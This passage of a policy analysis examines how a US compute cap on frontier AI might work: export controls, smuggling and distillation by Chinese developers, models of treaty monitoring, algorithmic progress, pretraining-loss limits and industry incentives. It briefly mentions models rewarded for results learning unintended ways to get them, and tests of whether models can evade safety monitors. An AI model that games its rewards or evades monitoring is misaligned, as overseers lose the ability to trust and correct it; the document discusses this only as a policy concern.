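The November 2026 rule tries to close this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Data centres must check who owns their customers, much as pipelines had to check the papers for their oil. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or lose access to chips. Johnson's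 *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales have 90 days to get the new licences.

Smuggling is harder to measure. The research firm SemiAnalysis says more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, that is about 1.07 million chips. If each performed as well as an H100 and all worked together, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under three days. The chips are presumably scattered among many owners, but even a tenth of them would be enough for a frontier developer.

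SemiAnalysis also counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. It thinks Chinese developers may respond by training at home and using foreign data centres to serve customers. That would leave American officials with less information about the training, which is what a cap is meant to limit.

Some chip sales to China are legal. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain chips and began judging applications case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The rule limits total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the amount sold for use in the United States.

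This quota could badly undermine a domestic cap. If American customers bought 2 million units of a chip, Chinese customers could buy up to 1 million. A 15 per cent cap would let the American buyers use 300,000 for capabilities R&D, while the Chinese buyers could use all 1 million. Any government that capped training at home would need to reconsider these sales at the same time.

### Chips that China makes itself

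Export controls can make Chinese chips harder to produce, but they cannot stop a Chinese developer from using them. Taiwan's TSMC makes roughly 90% or more of the most advanced AI chips, and all other manufacturers, including China's, share the rest. The November rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use factories outside China because it gives those factories fewer ways to show that a chip is not restricted.

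Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the AI supply chain is easier to control than the one for nuclear material. Each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. But export controls give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain, and American officials have no power over a chip that is made and used entirely in China.

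### Distillation, theft and publication

A follower can also learn from American models without many chips. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service. In November Reuters quoted an American official who called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people who knew the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

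An American company can close accounts that send its model a suspicious number of questions, but a developer that wants to train its own model on the answers can spread its questions over many accounts. Stealing the model itself could transfer even more capability. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to protect their models against a hostile state, so China might obtain superhuman AI soon after the United States built it. Slowing the development of capabilities while improving security could therefore leave the United States with a larger lead.

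The group's proposal to make companies publish their safety research would also make it available to foreign developers, who would not need deception or theft to get it. The proposal would let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture.

Estimates of China's lag behind the United States depend on which models and abilities one compares. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the American lead at four to eight months. In October Epoch AI estimated that models with downloadable weights, the best of which are Chinese, were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated on 3 December that the best such model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on general benchmarks. His comparison leaves out American companies' unreleased models, so the full gap is probably larger.

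### Would a domestic cap hand China the lead?

If a cap slows American companies but not Chinese ones, China could overtake the United States. China might then have the most capable AI systems and fewer safeguards, in which case the cap would have made the world more dangerous.

The AI Futures Project replies that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress. If American companies stopped, Chinese companies would have no better models to distil and fewer new algorithms to copy. The group estimates that Chinese companies would take about a year to catch up, and the United States could speed up again if they came close. China might also regulate its own companies.

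The crux is how much of the follower's progress comes from the leader. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, divides that progress into the follower's own research and diffusion, meaning whatever it learns from the leader. Diffusion slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn. If u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts, and both had been advancing at the same speed, then

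catch-up time ÷ original lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u.

If diffusion supplies 80 per cent of the follower's progress, u is about 4 and the ratio is 2, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. It needs about 8.3 months if diffusion supplies half of its progress, and six months if diffusion supplies none.

Gan took both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up from the AI Futures Project and calculated how much diffusion they imply, so the 12 months are not independent support for the group's estimate. The implied share was 81 per cent in the full model, where research also speeds up over time. Nobody has measured that share directly.

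A cap might preserve the American lead for longer than a complete halt would, because some research would continue. In Gan's model, the leader stays ahead indefinitely if it uses at least 0.86 per cent of its compute for capabilities research. Both the 5 and 15 per cent caps are well above that. But Gan assumes that the follower's own research is about 13 per cent as fast as the leader's at full speed. If it were half as fast, the same formula would require 12.5 per cent, and the leader would eventually lose its lead under a 5 per cent cap. Chips made in China, rented abroad or smuggled all raise the requirement.

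Keeping the lead is also not the same as reducing the danger, because the follower could cause a catastrophe too. Gan compares several American policies while China continues at full speed:

| American policy | Chance of catastrophe in either country | Shortest catch-up time along the way |
|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 80% | 9.9 months |
| 12-month pause, with research compute moved to safety | 29% | 0 months |
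| 5% for capabilities R&D, 25% for safety | 41% | 4.5 months |
| Delay before new models may do AI research | 87% | 3.9 months |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 1.5 months |

The last two rules reduce the danger from American companies, but they slow development mostly near the end. This gives the follower time to narrow the gap while its own systems are most dangerous. A risk ceiling can therefore be the worst choice when another country is racing, even if it looks best for one country considered alone.

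These figures assume that the danger ends in both countries as soon as either reaches the final level of AI. If the follower instead continues to that level, the chance of catastrophe is 94 per cent with the 12-month pause and 99 per cent without restraint. The case for one country slowing down alone therefore depends heavily on how well the winner could protect everyone else.

### How long could a mutual pause last?

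If both countries stop capabilities research and continue safety research, neither gains on the other. Under the same assumption about when the danger ends, a 12-month mutual pause reduces Gan's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 27 per cent, and a 24-month pause reduces it to 7 per cent.

But chips keep accumulating during the pause. As in Gan's other papers, compute doubles every six months, so the later a follower secretly restarts training, the faster it can catch up. The leader has until then to discover the breach and respond. Gan then asks whether monitoring that deters cheating would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement.

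In the worked example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival does not respond in time, and falls back to 1.0 if it does. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught in time, p, satisfies

1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) = 2.5,

which gives p = 32 per cent. If monitoring finds a breach at an average rate of m times a month, the chance of finding it within w months is 1 − e^(−m × w). Reaching 32 per cent requires m × w to be at least 0.383, so a shorter window needs more monitoring. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating.

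| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would be supportable through month 31.8. After that, the example's 36-month pause would end before a country that cheated could catch up, so Gan's game no longer applies. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never agree to cooperate.

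The payoffs and monitoring costs are invented, and Gan calls the dates conditional boundaries, not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The example also assumes that the leader can restart immediately after a finding, that findings are always correct, and that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If restarting takes two months, the date falls from 18.9 to 10.9. If the follower's window also shrinks as compute grows, the date can fall to 12.4.

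The initial lag matters even more. If the lag were three months, as in Raschka's comparison, and diffusion still supplied 80 per cent of the follower's progress, the simple formula would give a catch-up time of about six months. That is less than the 6.89 months needed at this monitoring cost, so the countries could not sustain an agreement even on its first day.

Gan's result shows when monitoring deters cheating by making it unprofitable, but a cautious government could reasonably consider that standard far too weak. At the monitoring level in the example, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains.

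The dates are less robust than the general point, which is that the response window shrinks as long as compute grows, even if the visible gap between the countries stays the same. The window would stop shrinking if an agreement also stopped the growth of compute, which is a good reason to combine a pause with limits on chip production, such as Plan A's permits. Plan A's pause is meant to last five years, far beyond any date in Gan's main example. Matching the follower's safety research to the leader's would also help, because it makes cooperation more valuable. In the example, this moves the limit from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

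### What would the United States and China have to show each other?

Each country would first have to account for its chips, including those its companies own or rent abroad. The AI Futures Project is particularly concerned about "dark compute", meaning unmonitored chips outside the agreement. This inventory would also show how quickly compute was growing, and therefore how much time remained to respond to a breach.

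Next, each would have to prove what the declared chips were doing. Amodo (2026), in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, suggests checking three claims: that certain chips only run finished models, that a model in use is the one that passed agreed tests, and that any permitted training uses the agreed code and data. Inspectors would check these narrow claims without seeing model weights or customers' data. Amodo is a hardware company that builds verification tools, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. It says governments and AI companies still need to decide which claims matter most.

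The countries would also need proof of cheating before the cheater caught up. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats at month 12 catches up 8.61 months later. Detection that took ten months would have been fast enough at the start of the pause but would be too slow by then. The deadline for detection would therefore have to shorten as compute grew, and leave enough time to judge the evidence and restart training.

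Belfield suggests offering access to advanced chips only to countries that accept inspections and regulate frontier training. This could work for countries that depend on imported chips, but it would become less persuasive to China as its chip factories improved. China would probably want proof of American restraint in return, so American companies would have to open their records and data centres to checks that Chinese officials could trust.

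## Does limiting compute limit capability?

Even if every country obeyed a cap on compute, AI models would keep improving, because developers learn every year how to get better models out of the same number of FLOP. A barrel of crude oil, by contrast, holds about as much energy now as it did in the 1930s, so Texas limited the supply of fuel when it limited barrels. Freezing compute would slow AI progress, but a regulator could not tell by how much from measuring compute alone.

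### Why the same compute produces better models each year

Part of the gain in capability comes from better algorithms and data. A developer might redesign a model so that it learns more from each page of text, or replace repetitive pages with more useful ones. MIRI cites an estimate that such improvements cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year.

Two of Meta's models suggest that developers can reach similar capability with less compute over time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* includes scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, scored 127.7 in July 2024, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, scored 126.9 that December. If both models trained on the same amount of text, the later one needed about a sixth of the compute. One pair of models is weak evidence,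 especially as the scores have wide margins of error and distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, can also produce a strong small model.

Reinforcement learning adds capability after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Epoch AI found that the best score on its own index had risen about 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than before. The acceleration roughly coincided with a greater focus on reinforcement learning and the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

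These gains might not continue at the same rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of compute spending. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, when METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year.

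Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer. Epoch AI's score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from a version that could write up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 4 × 10^11 parameters that wrote that much would use

2 × (4 × 10^11) × 64,000 = 5.1 × 10^16 FLOP

on one answer, or 128 times as much as on an answer of 500 tokens. None of this is training compute. A cap on training would therefore let a company keep improving its answers by spending more on each one.

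Finally, AI increasingly helps with the research itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress.

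The falling price of AI is a poor measure of algorithmic progress in training. Suppose the price of answering a question drops from 12 cents to 1 cent. Cheaper chips might account for a factor of two and lower profit margins for another two. The compute per answer would then have fallen only threefold, and that is the compute needed to run a model, not to train one. A regulator that treated the whole twelvefold drop as algorithmic progress would tighten a training cap much too quickly.

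### How quickly would the cap have to shrink?

Suppose the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of a each year. After t years, a fixed cap C permits what once took

C × a^t.

To hold capability constant, the regulator would have to cut the cap to

C ÷ a^t.

If a is 3, a cap of 10^26 FLOP permits after two years what once took 9 × 10^26. The table also shows a slower and a faster rate:

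| Yearly factor a | What a fixed cap of 10^26 FLOP permits after two years, in today's terms | Cap that would hold capability constant after two years | Cut needed each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 5.6% |
| 3 | 9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 8.7% |
| 9 | 8.1 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 16.7% |

The last row shows what would happen if algorithms improved at twice the usual speed. Two years of progress would fit into one, so the yearly factor would be 3 × 3 = 9, not 6. If AI speeds up AI research, a regulator's estimate of a could become badly outdated within months.

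Even a small error in estimating a compounds over time. If the regulator assumes that a is 3 and it is really 5, the cap after two years permits 2.8 times as much as intended. The regulator would have to discover the error from the models themselves.

A pacing policy might allow some progress, such as letting the equivalent of today's compute double each year. If a were 3, the regulator would then multiply the cap by two thirds each year, which is a much easier target but still requires the cap to fall.

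A shrinking cap eventually becomes hard to enforce. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI would allow outside a monitored facility, can perform about 2 × 10^23 useful operations in a year. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of 3 each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take only that much in about five years and eight months. By then inspectors would have to find sites no larger than a single room. If the factor is 9, this would happen in less than three years.

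### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes this to algorithmic progress that has outpaced growth in compute. Many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26, a phrase that the pseudonymous *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes from Anthropic's post.

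The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, may have used more. He guesses that the first version of Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He also suspects that one of the smaller models was trained partly using Mythos 5, in which case its total would not include the compute used to train Mythos 5.

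The disclosure weakens the case for thresholds set at 10^26. According to backslashN, Anthropic's number includes reinforcement learning, so it is directly comparable with the threshold in California's SB 53. A model below that threshold would not need the report that California requires for larger ones, even if it were among the best in the world. The original FRONTIER Act used the same threshold, and officials could not have lowered it. Europe's threshold of 10^25 probably covers more of the best models, though a model that used considerably less than 10^26 could fall below that too.

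This also affects international agreements. Plan A would make algorithmic advances public, on the assumption that governments could monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN worries that unmonitored clusters could soon be large enough, if they are not already. Nesov is less alarmed, because the risk depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. By Nesov's rough guess, methods that became available in 2026 cut the compute needed to a third, so matching the first version of Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 FLOP, or about a month on 100,000 H100s. A site that large would be difficult to hide, but several companies could own one.

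A cap on total compute would affect Anthropic much more than a per-run threshold, because the company could keep its training runs small and still use a great deal of compute. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, so that quarter's spending could pay for about 70 of them. Much of the money goes to serving customers, but if 73 per cent goes to other work, as it did in the first half of the year, that share could still pay for more than 50.

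### A limit on how well models predict text

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. For each token in a test text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

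loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss.

Loss and perplexity both fall as a model's predictions improve. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI has tracked this measure privately since at least 2019. From GPT-3.5 on, OpenAI has used a sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7), and models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss fell to about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1).

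Pachocki wants developers to commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Each developer would measure its own models, and Pachocki does not say who would settle disputes.

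The great advantage of a loss limit over a compute cap is that it does not need to shrink as pretraining improves. If a developer finds a way to reach the same loss with a third of the compute, the limit stays the same, so the regulator never has to estimate a for pretraining. A METR employee, speaking personally, considers perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

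Loss has also remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. A developer can measure loss during pretraining, before spending money on the later stages, so a regulator could stop a model earlier than it could with a test of finished capabilities.

OpenAI published the losses of 13 models along with the proposal. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. The lines show loss falling by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would take more than six years at the earlier pace but takes about 11 months at the later one.

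Radar Digital reports that METR puts the speed-up at four- to tenfold, and that measures of what the models can do have not accelerated as much. Researchers disagree about why. Loss falls when a developer uses more compute as well as when its algorithms improve, so the curve alone does not reveal the value of a. The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts Ord's explanation but says it is possible.

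### Kaplan's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the data and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve in return. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but objects to using it as the basis for a limit.

The main objection is that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, and Faisal gives the figures:

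| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, which scored 12 points higher. In Kaplan's view, a low loss roughly indicates the least a model can do, but not the most. The tests used different settings, so the exact gaps between scores are uncertain, but the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is too large for the different settings to explain all of it.

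Kaplan also expects that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. That "may be a more dangerous path", according to the post that The Rupture Brief quotes, because a model rewarded for results can learn to get them in ways its developer did not intend. Developers could also use the time to find better training methods.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence on how much progress would continue. The paper studied reasoning models with downloadable weights. Among those whose pretrained versions predicted text equally well, index scores rose 52 per cent as fast as they did at the frontier of the whole group (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75). If the same applies to the leading companies, which Ivanov is unsure of, a limit on loss could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Under a real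 limit, developers would put more effort into everything outside pretraining, so progress could well continue at more than half its previous pace.

Larsen and colleagues also object that a developer could game the measure. As an extreme example, it could train a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would give that letter a probability of zero, so its loss on any text containing a Z would be infinite, and no limit on loss would apply to it. An auditor would easily spot this trick, but a developer could try subtler ones, such as training for something other than predicting the next token. Auditors might then need to read the training code and briefly retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities.

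Pachocki also acknowledges that losses are hard to compare between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. They may also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose a passage is 250 tokens for one model, with an average loss of 0.90 per token, and 225 tokens for another, with an average loss of 1.00. Both have a total loss of 225, so they predict the passage equally well, but a rule barring losses below 0.95 per token would allow only the second. Measuring loss per character on a common text would solve this. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could produce a shared test fairly easily.

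A limit on pretraining loss could let algorithmic progress build up unused. Suppose the limit lasts two years while researchers keep making pretraining three times as efficient each year. On the day it ends, a developer can use methods worth a ninefold increase in compute. Someone might also leak or steal the methods before then. Caps on capabilities R&D have a similar problem, because a company that had moved its chips to other work could quickly move them back.

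Larsen and colleagues still favour a loss limit if a reasonable third party adjudicates it. They consider it incomplete, but think that companies could amend it and that even a temporary delay is worth having. They would like it much better if it also limited research into pretraining algorithms.

Kaplan wants to replace the single limit with three measurements: a score for the finished model's capabilities, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors embedded in the companies would check the results, including those for unreleased models. This plan would cover reinforcement learning and more directly measure the dangers that a regulator cares about, but the measurements would involve more judgement than the single limit. Kaplan connects the plan to a proposal by Dario Amodei for delays before companies use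 new models in AI research.

### Could a regulator cap a capability score?

The obvious candidate for a capability score is a composite index. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, as an unofficial guide called *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. It places models and benchmarks on the same scale. In a standard version of the method,

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (A − D))),

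where A is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s describes how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a benchmark scores 50 per cent. The method can combine results even if nobody has tested every model on every benchmark, so new and harder tests can join the scale as old ones wear out.

Benchmarks become worse at distinguishing between models as scores approach the maximum. With an invented s of 0.2, a model 10 points above a benchmark's difficulty scores 88 per cent, and one 20 points above it scores 98 per cent. The second model is much more capable, but its score is only slightly higher. Understanding AI, a newsletter, gives a real example from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4 by 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors,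 so a model that answers correctly can hardly score above 93.

An index is also an imprecise basis for a legal limit. In late 2025 Epoch AI gave Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 149.9, with a confidence interval of 146.6 to 152.6. If the law had set a limit of 150, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model complied. GPT-5.2's interval was eight points wide, equal to nearly six months of progress at the frontier. Frontier scores rose about 17 points a year, from 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 154 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

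A model's score also depends on the version of the index. The o3 model scores 149 on Anthropic's version but 146.8 on Epoch AI's. Scores vary with how long a model is allowed to reason before answering, too, so the law would have to specify both the version and the reasoning time.

Limiting the growth of capabilities instead of their level would make some of these errors less important, but the growth rate depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that progress on its own index sped up by 90 per cent in 2024, while progress on METR's time horizons sped up by 40 per cent. A regulator could reasonably use a range of such measures to decide when to tighten a compute cap, but capping any one of them directly would lead to repeated disputes about testing.

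### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the closest thing so far to an outside inspection of how fast a frontier developer is improving its models. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about 15 interviews. They saw data on training compute, pretraining, reinforcement learning and the scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

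METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate based on Anthropic's index, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4.

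That lower figure could mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. It could also mean rival companies tune their models more closely to the tests. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also says AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

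Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could say that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

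Bot Mutiny reports that the redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. A regulator would need these estimates to decide how quickly a compute cap should shrink. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of its split of compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, saying it looked as though Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in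 2027*, 2026).

METR needed Anthropic's consent for access and acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A government regulator would not have to accept those terms. It could see the confidential evidence and publish only its conclusion, much as a bank supervisor can keep a bank's files secret. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. The assessment shows that outsiders can estimate a company's pace, but even after eleven weeks of privileged access, the estimate can be uncertain by a factor of two or more.

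### Could a compute cap slow the algorithms too?

The shrinking-cap calculation treats a as fixed, but a cap might reduce it. Researchers have to test new algorithms, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. The number of chips they have limits how many ideas they can test at once. AI research agents also run on chips, so a company cannot replace its engineers with AI without using more compute.

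The size of this effect depends on what the regulator limits. A per-run threshold does not restrict smaller experiments, while a cap on all capabilities R&D restricts both the experiments and the AI agents that help design them.

In Gan's models, quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. Larsen and Dean's 15 per cent cap would divide their example company's R&D compute by about 4.3, so its research would run at slightly under half its former speed. If all developers made the same cut, and the training compute needed for a given capability had been falling by a factor of three each year (a = 3), that yearly factor would drop to about 1.7. Over two years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 2.9 instead of nine, or by about 1.8 with a 5 per cent cap.

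This is a strong argument for capping research compute as a whole instead of individual training runs. Its weak point is the assumption that the speed of research depends on compute. If good ideas matter more than the number of experiments, a would fall less. AI might also get better at choosing which experiments to run, so that researchers learned more from each chip-hour.

METR's findings do not establish whether limiting compute would limit capability. Anthropic's progress accelerated without faster growth in training compute, so something else must have improved. But Anthropic's total spending on compute was still growing about fourfold a year, and nobody has observed what happens to a frontier developer's research when its supply of chips stops growing. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted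 the details, so outsiders cannot tell how important compute for experiments was in that analysis.

A compute cap would also leave developers free to adopt algorithms they have already discovered but not yet used. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks there could be a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. If that happens before a cap takes effect, the regulator would have to set a much lower initial limit.

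## Whom would a cap favour, and how would it end?

Texas defended prorationing as conservation, but many producers supported it because it also kept prices up. A compute cap's official purpose would be safety, but it too might raise the profits of some of the companies it restrained. Anyone who profits from a cap has a reason to keep it, so who gains also affects how it could end.

### Scarcity rent

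When a legal limit holds supply below what buyers want, the price rises above the cost of supplying the last unit. Economists call the difference scarcity rent, and it goes to whoever holds the right to supply.

Suppose a state's wells produce 1 million barrels a day, and each barrel sells for 60 cents, which just covers its cost and a normal profit. The state then limits output to 800,000 barrels, and the price rises to $1. The owners now earn a rent of 40 cents a barrel, or $320,000 a day. Refiners pay that extra $320,000 and get 200,000 fewer barrels. Texas gave away its allowables (the amounts each well was permitted to produce), so the rent went to the well owners. Owners of weak wells benefited particularly, because they got the higher price without having to cut output.

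A cap on capabilities R&D would have a different effect because it limits research rather than sales. Larsen and Dean's example company would have to move 49 per cent of its compute out of R&D. If it used all of that to serve customers, it would have about three and a half times as much compute for them as before. Existing models might then become cheaper, while the right to train the next model would be scarce.

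If companies can trade permits, that right has a market price. In the earlier example of four developers, the permits were worth $800 million a month. The developers keep that value unless the government auctions the permits. But free permits would not make the resulting models cheaper. A developer that uses a permit gives up the chance to sell it for $8 million, so it has the same reason to charge a high price as a developer that bought one.

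Companies could also gain from a cap without permits. They spend heavily on research partly to keep up with each other. In the first half of 2026, about $6.5 billion of Anthropic's compute spending, more than half the total, went to uses other than serving paying customers. A company that cut this spending while its rivals did not would fall behind. If the law made every company cut by the same proportion, they might keep their ranking. They might also earn revenue by running existing models on the freed chips, as the AI Futures Project points out.

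It is less clear that their shareholders would benefit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, advertises a potential market of $30 trillion. Today's models earn far less than that, so delaying their successors could make the company less valuable. A cap would probably do more to protect the leaders' positions than to raise their profits.

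### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, an investor who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, thinks the companies want regulation because it would protect them, which he calls regulatory capture. While still at the White House, he accused Anthropic of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering" that was hurting start-ups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing".

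The argument rests largely on fixed costs. A compliance bill of $10 million, for instance, is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 20 per cent for one earning $50 million. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei proposed a law requiring risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside the companies. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports Sacks's reply that large developers could absorb these costs but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models businesses use. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) adds that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complex certification process.

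The large companies could also benefit from stricter treatment of open-weight models, which anyone can download and which compete with their paid services. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports Amodei's concern that a developer cannot withdraw such a model or update its safeguards after releasing it. Supporters of open models value this lack of control because it means no single company decides who can use them.

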